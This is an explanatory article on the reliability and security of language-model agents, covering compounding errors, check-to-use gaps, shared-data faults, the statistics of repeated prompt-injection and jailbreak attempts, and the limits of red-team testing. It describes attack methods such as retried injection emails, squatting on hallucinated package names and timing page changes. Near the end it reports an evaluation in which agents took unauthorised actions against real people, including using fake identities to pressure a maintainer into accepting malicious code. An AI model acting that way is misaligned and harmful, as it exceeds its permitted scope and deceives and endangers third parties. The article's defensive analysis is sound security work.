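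Mandl and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that paths can diverge early and still lead to the same final result. They add that a check at the end may come too late if a run has already had irreversible effects. Two runs of the shop's assistant may both end by refusing a refund, even if one has already emailed the customer's address to the courier.

### Errors over many steps

If each of 20 steps is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 50 steps it falls to 36%. Qi and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue against letting a model run its own loop. In their example, an agent has to fetch and summarise eight web pages. An ordinary program loop visits each page exactly once, while a model that chooses the next page each time may fetch the first one twice, skip the fifth or stop early.

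They also report that their agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran its loop in ordinary code, scored 86.8% with at most 15 steps on OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The comparison favours their argument, but the two agents probably differed in more than what ran the loop.

The steps in a real chain are not independent. One error can make the next more likely. For example, an agent that opens the wrong order record will base its later steps on that record. A single misreading of the request can also spoil every step. But an error can also make later errors less likely, as when a failed tool call returns a message that leads the model to check its work.

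If each of 20 steps is right in 98% of runs, between 60% and 98% of runs will be fully correct, depending on how often errors occur together. The figure is 60% if no two errors fall in the same run, and 98% if all the errors fall in the same 2% of runs, which are then wrong at every step. The second case has a higher success rate but may be worse for the shop, since one bad run could misread the order, pay the wrong person and send a false confirmation.

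A run can also recover from a wrong step if the step was reversible, so the 67% is not a forecast of how often the task succeeds. It is a better estimate for consequential actions such as payments, where correcting the mistake later doesn't recover the money.

### Approving one thing and running another

Time-of-check to time-of-use is a long-known security fault. For example, a program checks that a user may open a file and then opens it by name. In between, an attacker makes the name point to another file, so the program opens something it never checked. In an agent, the gap is often much longer, because the model may spend seconds computing its next action after reading the data. The length of the gap also depends on how busy the model's server is, which makes it a hidden input.

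Lilienthal and Hong (2025) made the first study of this fault in language-model agents, *Mind the Gap*. They took 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel and office tools, and labelled by hand those in which one tool call relies on what an earlier call found. They found a possible gap in 56 of the 66 tasks, meaning an opportunity for the fault and not a successful attack. A 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers under this fault, one of which is *Mind the Gap*.

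In a study of browser agents, Jiang and colleagues describe a fault in which the target of an action changes before the agent carries it out. On the Forbes homepage, an agent saw a link and decided to click at that position, but an advertisement appeared there while the model was still working, so the click opened the advertisement. An attacker who controls a page can time such a change deliberately, without injecting instructions or affecting the model.

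Ten open-source agents were tested on nine constructed pages and five real websites, and every agent failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that click at screen coordinates failed when the layout moved. Agents that identify a button by its identity in the page's code often avoided this, because the click either reached the right button or failed, but they still failed when the button's meaning changed. In one test, the user allowed a ticket purchase up to $600. The price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it, and the agent pressed the correct button even though the price was now over the limit.

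Both papers describe attempts to narrow the gap. Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of tool calls into one so that the model did not run between them, which cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Their other two defences were weaker. Rewriting the user's request reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and an automatic monitor found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Together, the three defences cut the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. The 12% presumably counts only what the monitor could detect, since hand labelling found many more possible gaps.

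Jiang and colleagues' defence records every relevant change to the page while the model plans, and cancels the action if it finds any. This shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second but cannot close it, because browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page. A page that changes constantly might also cause so many cancellations that the agent gets little done.

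The model can create the same gap even when nothing changes in the outside world. Suppose the assistant proposes a refund of £18 and a manager approves it. If the orchestrating code sends "approved" back to the model and the model writes the refund request again, the new request is not guaranteed to say £18. The model will usually copy the approved figure from its input, but the payment service still acts on a different request from the one the manager approved. The same problem occurs if the manager approves "the amount on the order record" and someone edits the record before the system reads it again to make the payment.

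### Agents that share data

When several agents work on the same records, each one becomes a hidden input to the others. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes an agent's work as a read, a long period of generation, and a write. In a constructed example, a booking agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it drafts the reservation, another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent then books for the 14th. Khan calls this stale generation, and adapts it and several related faults from database theory. A database can usually undo a bad transaction, but an agent may have already sent an email or made a payment.

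Simpler losses happen in working software. Khan tested Letta, a system that lets agents share a block of memory. Four agents were asked at the same time to read a plan and add a step. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error message because agents overwrote each other's changes. Letta's documentation warns of this. If a lost addition had been a note that a customer was under investigation for fraud, the other agents would have acted without that information.

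The order of actions can also change. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, runs all the tool calls from one model output at the same time, so a fast call can take effect before a slower one that the model listed first. Khan gave models a five-step job that began with creating a database and ended with sending live traffic to it. GPT-4o-mini requested several steps at once in all 30 runs, and in 22 of those runs the steps took effect in the wrong order. In some runs live traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time and never had the problem. A provider that changed the model behind an alias could therefore introduce this fault without any change to the customer's code.

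The framework was real but the tools and their delays were simulated, so the rate of 22 out of 30 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The more general finding is that LangGraph returned the results to the conversation in the order of the requests, even when the actions had happened in another order, so an investigator who read only the transcript would see nothing wrong. When Khan made the framework wait for each call to finish before starting the next, the ordering errors disappeared.

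It is unclear how common these faults are in deployed systems. Khan ran his detector for stale generation on 600 recorded runs from a public collection and found no cases. But most of those systems pass messages and do not edit shared data during generation, and his software could not read the other half of the collection. A stale value also matters only if the agent uses it. When Khan replaced stale values with current ones, agents that reviewed a document changed their decision in all 43 cases, while agents that wrote new text changed theirs in none of 100.

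Two standard methods prevent stale generation. Locking makes other agents wait until the first has finished with the data. In a job that passed customer tickets between three agents, it removed all the stale results but raised the cost by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other method lets every agent work freely and rejects a write if the data behind it has changed, so the agent has to generate its answer again. This added little or nothing to the cost when conflicts were rare. In a test with many conflicts, each rejected write required about one new generation. An early version of the check skipped operations that only read data, and 3% of the ticket runs still ended with a stale result.

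## Repeated attempts: how small failure rates become successful attacks

Many of the faults described so far appear in only a small share of runs. A shop may consider one odd reply in 200 emails reliable enough, but an attacker can send 200 emails and needs only one to work. Security teams therefore often measure the attack success rate at k attempts, which is the share of targets on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

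### From one attempt to many

Suppose a fraudster's email has a probability p of triggering a refund each time the assistant reads it. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The email that failed on Monday and worked on Tuesday had a 3% chance of working each time. The chance of at least one refund is 26% if the fraudster sends it 10 times, 78% at 50 times, and 95% at 100. If each attempt has a small probability p of working, the fraudster needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of at least one refund, which is 23 attempts at 3% and about 350 at 0.2%. Making the assistant ten times as resistant means the fraudster must send about ten times as many emails, which a script can do at almost no cost.

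The formula describes a single target. Published attack rates are usually averages over many targets, and putting an average into the formula gives an answer that is too high. Suppose an email works 30% of the time at 10 shops out of 100 and never works at the other 90. The average is 3%, so the formula predicts that 15 attempts will succeed at 37% of the shops. They will actually succeed at nearly all of the 10 weak shops and none of the others, or about 10% of the total. The formula overestimates success whenever p differs between targets, because the chance of surviving k attempts, (1 − p)ᵏ, is a convex function of p, so its average over the targets is higher than its value at the average p.

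Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a pre-release test in which Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, targeted the model while it operated a computer through the screen. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded when the model reasoned at length before acting. If attempts were independent and all had that chance of success, about 9 of the scenarios should have had at least one success. Only one did, and about 15 of its 200 attempts succeeded, a rate of about 7.5%. In a similar test on coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. The same calculation predicts at least one success in 27 of the 40 scenarios, but attempts succeeded in 13.

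### A model of targets that differ

Most of the statistical work on repeated attempts concerns jailbreaks, which are user prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. The same arithmetic applies to repeated prompt injections, which come from outside material rather than from the user.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) showed that the success rate climbs steeply when an attacker keeps trying randomly altered versions of a request. The rise was regular. On logarithmic scales, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly in a straight line as the number of attempts grew. The slope differed between attacks and models, though, and nobody could predict it in advance.

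Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive this pattern from differences between targets. Each harmful request has its own success probability θ, which stays the same from one attempt to the next. Across requests, θ follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape:

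density of θ ∝ θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1)

A request with success probability θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution and simplifying for large N gives

success rate at N attempts ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The share of requests that have survived so far is C · N^(−α), so ten times as many attempts multiply it by 10^(−α). If α is 1, a tenth of the survivors remain. If α is 0.3, half of them do.

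α describes how rare the very resistant requests are. When α is small, many requests have a success probability close to zero and take many attempts to succeed, so the success rate climbs slowly. One passage in the paper wrongly links a small α to rapid growth, which contradicts the paper's own formula. β mainly affects the other end of the curve, where the easy requests are.

The practical use is to predict the result of a long attack from a short one. Feng and colleagues make n attempts per request, estimate α from the results, and extrapolate from the success rate they measured at n:

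success rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate at n) · (n/N)^α

For example, if 40% of requests have fallen after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 70% should have fallen after 1,000.

The prediction method was tested on 159 harmful requests, with three kinds of attack, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automatic judges that decided whether an answer counted as harmful. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for the comparison method. The comparison method put each request's measured success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and averaged the results, which allows for differences between requests. But it gave a request with no successes in 100 attempts a rate of zero, and so predicted that attacks on that request would never succeed.

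Even the better method underestimated the attack success rate in 9 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Its largest miss was for an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals, used on GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. A security team relying on such a forecast would want to allow for a higher true rate.

Single-attempt success rates can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the same attack succeeded less often on the first attempt than an attack that adds specially generated text to the request, but it had overtaken that attack by the 15th attempt. A team that ranked threats by first-attempt success would have put these two in the wrong order for any attacker who can script repeated attempts.

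The Beta model assumes that every target has a nonzero chance of being compromised, so its extrapolated success rate always approaches 100% as N grows. But some targets may be immune, for example because the assistant has no tool that could do what the attacker wants. Feng and colleagues also warn that α and β are specific to one set of requests, attack, model and judge, and that the forecast may change if any of these does.

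### Published figures

Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, a set of attacks it built with Gray Swan, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and other developers. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5.

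Figures for two older Claude models cover more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Model | Success at 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Predicted if independent |
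|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (graphical interface) | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

The prediction is too high in every row. Rounding does not explain the gap even at the smallest rate, because the formula would still give 2.2% if the 0.2% for Opus 5 were really 0.15%. The gap is widest at 100 and 200 attempts, when attacks have already succeeded against the weak targets and the remaining attempts go to the strong ones.

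The three figures for Opus 4.5 also allow a rough check of the Beta model. A Beta distribution that matches the results at 1 and 10 attempts predicts about 85% at 100, which is closer than 99% to the reported 63% but still far too high. Some of the targets may have been close to immune, which a short test could not reveal, but three data points are too few to tell.

In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes the Opus 5 figures and concludes that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter replied that the paper Schneier linked to is about jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. On either view, current models still fail some of the time, and how useful that failure rate is to an attacker depends on the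 number of attempts. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

### What counts as an attempt

A repeated attempt can send the same text again or try a different one. Resending a text that failed can succeed only if the system is non-deterministic. If the 15 attempts against Opus 5 were 15 different attacks, a deterministic model could have produced the same 2.0%.

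The system card does not define the term for this benchmark. It describes the result as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack after a number of attempts. The benchmark has a pool of 1,130 attacks for 28 scenarios, or about 40 per scenario. Both details suggest that the attempts were different attacks. For an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic said explicitly that the attacker had 100 attempts per environment and combined many different techniques. Shade also refines its attacks as it goes.

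A browser test in the Opus 5 card may come closer to measuring repeated attempts. It used 10 attempts in each of 129 environments that already contained an attack. Attempts succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, a fourfold difference. But at least one attempt succeeded in 11 environments for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5, so the two models were almost equally easy to break for an attacker who can try ten times. The per-attempt rates differ more because, in the environments where each model was vulnerable, Opus 5 failed about four times in ten and Sonnet 5 only a little more than once.

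Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repetition alone in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They gave Llama 2-7B, a small open model, 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak and had it answer each one 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default in the program they used to run it. When the model had answered each request only once, it had refused all 50. Within 100 answers, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, according to the strictest of their automatic judges. The wording of each request stayed the same, so the difference came from the sampler.

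### How scoring changes the result

The figure of one half depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same experiment in several ways:

- A search for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" counted an answer as a success if it contained none of them. By this test, the model gave in on 100% of the requests.
- A classifier trained on human preferences put the figure at 80%.
- A larger language model, which checked whether the answer was specific and convincing as well as whether it was a refusal, put it at 50%.
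- One author read through the answers and estimated about 42%, by what the paper calls subjective judgment.

Some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text that contained words from the request but would be useless to an attacker.

Repetition makes such mistakes matter more, because the formula also applies to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 100 answers to the same request is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A model that never failed would then appear to fail on most requests.

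Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize from their result that safety training makes harmful answers less probable without ruling them out. Their evidence is limited to one old model and 50 requests, but judging errors alone can't easily explain the manual estimate of 42% when the single-answer rate was zero.

Variation can also work against the attacker. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) took jailbreak prompts that had succeeded once and required them to pass ten checks in a row. The success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, including a drop from 96% to 80% for one well-known attack method. This seems to suggest that many published attacks work partly by luck and would succeed less often in practice than reported.

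However, the fall disappeared completely when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, and they conclude that the judge caused all of it. A result this flat also suggests that the judge was re-scoring the same answers in all ten checks. If so, the experiment could not measure how much the target model's answers vary. The evidence that non-determinism hinders attackers is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

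An attacker can also select prompts that work reliably. When Monteuuis and colleagues kept only prompts that had passed ten times during the search, the share that later passed all ten checks rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. The extra searching takes time, but the attacker can do it before sending anything to the target.

The reliability an attacker needs depends on the goal. The fraudster needs only one refund from many emails, so variation between runs helps. An attack that needs three separate model decisions to go wrong in the same run, each with a 30% chance, works only 2.7% of the time if the decisions are independent. Variation hurts that attacker, but repetition can make up for it. Over 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one success is 94%.

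### Rate limits and detection

The shop can defend against repeated attempts by limiting how many emails it processes from each customer. If an email has a 0.2% chance of success, a fraudster needs 500 attempts on average. At a limit of ten emails a day per customer, that takes about 50 days with one account, or one day with 50 accounts. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the shop can tell that the accounts belong to one person.

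Detection changes the arithmetic more. Suppose the shop notices each failed attempt with probability d and then blocks the fraudster for good. The chance that the fraudster succeeds before this happens is

p / (p + (1 − p) · d)

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success (p) and the shop notices 5% of failed attempts (d), the fraudster has about a 4% chance of succeeding before being blocked. If the shop notices only 1% of failed attempts, that chance rises to 17%. Without detection, a fraudster who keeps trying eventually succeeds. Noticing even a small share of failed attempts can therefore protect the shop more than further reducing an already low p, provided the fraudster can't get around the block.

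Anthropic makes a similar point about its own tests, in which attackers could practise on the exact scenarios and try many times. A real attacker usually does not know how the target is set up, and each further attempt raises the risk of detection. The measured rates may therefore overstate the danger to a particular shop.

Limiting attempts and watching for patterns of failure both work poorly when the attempts fall on different victims. As Anthropic notes, an attacker can put one malicious text on a public web page and reach every agent that reads it. If 10,000 assistants in different companies read the page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, about 20 will obey. Each company faces at most one attempt, which is too few to trigger a limit or reveal a pattern.

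Some attempts come from the defender's own software. If the shop's orchestrating code reruns the model after a timeout or a badly formatted answer, the fraudster gets a second attempt from the same email. A limit on the number of incoming emails does not cover this extra attempt.

### Whether a repeatable model would be safer

If an attacker gets a new chance each time they resend an email, making the model repeatable seems like a natural response, because an email that failed once would always fail.

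The fraudster could change the wording instead. Suppose there are many versions of the email, each with a 3% chance of success on an ordinary server, and the shop removes the random variation by computing the sampler's seed from the text. About 3% of the versions now work every time, and the rest never work. A fraudster who sends 50 different versions has a 78% chance of at least one success, the same as someone who sends 50 copies of one email to the ordinary server. Trivial changes may be enough, since the attack that only alters letters and capitals succeeded on about 90% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 attempts. However, Feng and colleagues' attempts also sampled a new answer from the model each time, so their result does not show how much the changes to the text contributed.

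Greedy decoding always picks the most probable choice, so if the refund has a 3% probability and the polite reply 97%, the assistant never pays out on that email. This removes the rare outputs that repeated attempts would eventually reach. The fraudster then has to find a wording that makes the refund the most probable choice, and the model will pay on that wording every time, except when the top choices are nearly tied. Whether the shop loses less to fraud depends on how hard such wordings are to find.

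Monteuuis and colleagues changed the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 and measured how often jailbreaks succeeded. The success rate changed by at most 18 percentage points, with some attacks doing best at low temperatures and others at high ones. The evaluation set had only 10 prompts, so each prompt accounted for 10 percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It does not support the idea that temperature 0 makes a model generally safer, but it cannot rule out a benefit in a particular application.

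Repeatability also makes a successful attack more useful to the attacker. On an ordinary server, an email with a 3% chance of working fails 32 times on average before it succeeds, and each failure gives the shop an opportunity to notice. On a repeatable system, a fraudster who can copy the shop's setup can search in private and send only the email that works. That email then works every time, starting with the first, until someone blocks it. The shop sees no failed attempts, so it can't rely on the detection formula.

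However, the copy has to match the shop's system closely. An email that works on a copy without the shop's own instructions, order records and help pages may fail on the real system, so the fraudster's private tests may be only a rough guide.

Programmers build software from packages, pieces of code that anyone can publish in a public registry. Coding assistants sometimes recommend a package that does not exist, and if they invent the same name consistently, they create an opening for attackers. An attacker who knows the name can register it, fill the package with malicious code and wait for programmers, or agents acting for them, to install it.

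This attack works only if the assistant invents the same name repeatedly, because otherwise the attacker could not guess which name to register. If one name comes up in a fifth of the answers to a common question, the attacker can find it by asking the question a few dozen times. Once the attacker registers that name, the assistant will recommend the attacker's package to a fifth of the people who ask. If the model were fully repeatable, everyone who asked in the same words would get the same false name. The attacker sends nothing to the victims and does not need to manipulate the model, so defences against prompt injection do not apply. Accepting only packages from an approved list would stop the attack whether or not the model's output varies.

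### Randomness as a defence

If predictable behaviour helps attackers, a defender might add randomness on purpose. Operating systems have long done this by loading programs at random memory addresses. An attack written for one address then usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. This has made many attacks harder, but if a server restarts after each crash, an attacker who can keep trying may eventually hit the right address.

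A support assistant faces the same difficulty. Suppose the shop writes five versions of its standing instructions and picks one at random for each email, and a fraudster's email defeats only one of them. Each attempt has a 20% chance of success, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 89%. It would be better for the shop to pick a version once for each customer and keep it. Resending the email would then gain nothing, though a fraudster with many accounts could still retry from each one.

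Randomness is a much stronger defense when it hides a secret that the attacker has to reproduce exactly. Some developers put a random string before and after outside text so that the model can tell where the text begins and ends. To fake the end of the text, an attacker has to guess the string. With 20 random letters there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, so 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ stays negligible for any realistic number of attempts. But the string protects only the boundary. The model may still obey an instruction inside the text, and the probability of that does not depend on the string's length.

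A shop can also make use of the model's variation by running it several times and paying only if every run approves the refund. An email with a 3% chance of success would have about one chance in 40 million of passing five independent runs. An email with a 95% chance would still pass 77% of the time, so the method stops attacks that depend on luck but not reliable ones. It also affects honest customers, because if the assistant approves a valid refund 95% of the time, 23% of valid refunds would go to a person. Here too, the figures assume that the runs are independent. A model that misreads an email once because of something in the email will tend to misread it in the other four runs.

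## Testing a system whose answers vary, and reconstructing its failures

A fraudster can exploit a rare failure by trying repeatedly, but the shop can easily miss it by testing too few times. If an email triggers a refund 3% of the time, a single test will miss the problem 97% of the time. A tester who sees one refusal learns that the assistant can refuse, but almost nothing about how often it issues the refund.

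### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the tester runs the email n times and no run pays a refund. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 200 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. It may well be zero, but at 1.5% a fraudster who sent the email 50 times would have a 53% chance of a refund. If one of the 200 runs fails, that upper limit rises to about 2.4%.

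The paper applies the rule to public sets of harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%. For 2,100 prompts, the largest set the paper reviewed, the limit is 0.14%. The paper also calculates that a model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts would pass a 313-prompt test 73% of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to below 5%.

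This kind of testing can't practically confirm very low failure rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure. It proposes proving most of a program's behaviour by logical analysis and sampling only the rest. The shop might do this for its orchestrating code, but nobody can currently do it for a large language model.

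The rule also depends on what the tester repeated. Two hundred runs of one email bound the failure rate for that email, while one run each of 200 emails bounds the average rate over emails of that kind, and a single email could still work every time. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers counted different things in the results it examined. OpenAI counted repeated runs of one task, Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A reader can't put these counts into the formula as if they were all counts of independent trials.

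Runs of the same email may not be independent either. If a tester runs the email 200 times overnight at temperature 0 on an idle server, the server may process each run in a batch of one and return the same answer every time. Those 200 answers count as one observation, and the email could get a different answer under daytime traffic.

#### When an attacker chooses the input

The rule of three applies to future emails only if they are selected in the same way as the tested ones. Suppose one possible email in 100,000 always triggers a refund and the rest never do. A test of 200 random emails will almost certainly trigger no refunds, and it will be correct to conclude that fewer than 1.5% of such emails trigger one. But a fraudster doesn't choose emails at random, and after finding one that works can send it repeatedly and get a refund every time.

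Running more random emails would not solve this, because a lower average does not measure the worst case. The shop can hire people to search for harmful emails, but, like Anderson's tiger teams, they may miss the one that works.

#### How many runs per prompt

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared 3 answers per prompt with 100. Estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 answers, so the paper suggests sampling each prompt only until its estimate is stable. This saves effort on prompts that fail often but risks missing rare failures, because an estimate of zero looks stable until the first failure occurs. If an email triggers a refund 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that 50 runs will produce no refunds.

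*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also sampled 100 answers per prompt at each temperature. A small Google model failed in about 5.5% of its answers even at temperature 0. This average does not distinguish prompts that fail occasionally from prompts that fail every time.

### Refusals that change between runs

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model's decision to refuse or comply changes. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests from two public test sets. They answered every request under 20 configurations (four temperatures with five seeds each), producing 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

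Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a request's 20 answers that received the most common label:

index = (number of answers with the most common label) / 20

If a model refuses twice, partly complies 11 times and fully complies 7 times, the index is 11/20, or 0.55. An index of 1 means that every answer got the same label. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, and between 6.7% and 12.0% of requests were unstable, depending on the model. The share of requests whose label changed at least once was higher:

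| Model | Changed across all 20 configurations | Changed across 5 seeds at temperature 0 | Changed across 5 seeds at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Some of these changes were between a refusal and a hedged answer that revealed little. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average instability rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The changes were also concentrated in certain subjects, with 89% of 112 requests about copyrighted material unstable, but none of 15 about self-harm. Answers seem to vary most when it is debatable whether the request is harmful at all.

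The seed has no effect at temperature 0, so changes there must come from the server's arithmetic or from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and could itself vary. To separate the two, Larsen looked for requests to which a model had given exactly the same text five times. Qwen 2.5 did this for 154 requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels to 9 of them. The judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of that model's 81 changes at temperature 0. If it was equally inconsistent on the other 722 requests, it would account for about 51 of the 81.

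The Llama results are stronger evidence that the model's own decisions change at temperature 0. For 643 requests, Llama produced exactly the same answer every time, and the judge labeled those identical answers inconsistently for only one request. Larsen could not check the judge this way on the other two models.

Larsen recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures. For Llama, one answer matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Even three answers matched it only 94.8% of the time at temperature 1. The majority label is useful for comparing models, but it is the wrong target for security. A request that the model refuses 15 times and answers 5 times counts as a refusal, yet an attacker would get through in a few attempts.

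Larsen also estimates that an attacker would need a median of two attempts to get full compliance. That figure covers only the 454 combinations of model and request, out of 3,504, in which at least one of the 20 answers fully complied. Twenty answers would usually miss a request that succeeds 1% of the time, so the figure leaves out the rare failures that repeated testing is meant to find. The experiment used small models and direct requests, without tools or injected text. A large model that runs an agent may be more or less stable.

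### Refusals that change with the batch

A server's rounding depends on how many requests it processes together. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether this alone can change a refusal. The study ran the same prompts at temperature 0 under different batch conditions and compared the labels. It included ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as a control, since batching might change all answers equally. The workshop paper has a single author and mostly tests models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

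In the first test, on three models, labels changed on 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the ordinary questions, which suggested that refusals were especially fragile. Kadadekar then had one reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes, and only 17 were real changes in behaviour. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words and the automatic scorer had misread one of the refusals. The corrected rate for safety prompts was about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected rate for ordinary questions, so scoring errors may explain most of the original difference.

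A larger test with 15 models did not find that safety answers changed more often than ordinary ones. The rate of change ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the models whose wording changed most under batching also changed their refusals most. More answers changed from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81), so the changes did not favour attackers overall.

The clearest evidence of the cause comes from Kadadekar, who reran, on one server, 55 prompts whose labels had previously changed. The labels of 22 prompts changed again with ordinary kernels, but with batch-invariant kernels all 55 labels and the full text of the answers stayed the same. The ordinary kernels were evidently responsible for the changes on this server with these prompts. The labels of the other 33 prompts did not change in the rerun even with ordinary kernels, which shows how hard it can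 be to reproduce a recorded batching fault.

Kadadekar's 0.16% and Larsen's 5% to 12% at temperature 0 differ partly because the studies measured variation differently. Larsen counted a request as changed if any of its five answers differed, used three labels and relied on a judge model. Kadadekar compared pairs of conditions and removed scoring errors by hand. Both studies found that some of the apparent variation came from the scoring, so an organization that measures its own assistant should read a sample of the changed answers before trusting the rate.

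Kadadekar advises testing a model with the batch setting and kernels it will use in production. At a rate of 0.16%, a shop that refuses 10,000 improper refunds a year might see around 16 of those decisions change because the batch setting or kernels differ. For most shops, sampling at a normal temperature would cause much more variation.

### Ten runs out of 122

Agents take many steps, so their rare behaviours can be far more serious than a changed refusal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking abilities of advanced models by giving agents a simulated network to break into. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes one such evaluation, in which seven models worked on two simulated networks over 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent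 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI found no such actions in the other 112 runs. Someone who read five of the 122 transcripts at random would miss all ten cases about 65% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, so a shorter test of that model could easily have found none. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. The remaining five models had no such cases, but they had only 44 runs in total.

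These counts come from one evaluation and do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere. The runs used different models and networks, and in some of them a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. The runs also affected each other. One agent left public messages with directions for using accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. The rule of three and the formula for repeated attempts both assume independent runs, so neither applies here. AISI had also switched off the providers' anti-hacking filters and allowed open internet access, a combination ordinary users would not encounter in this form.

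### Repeatable tests and sampled tests

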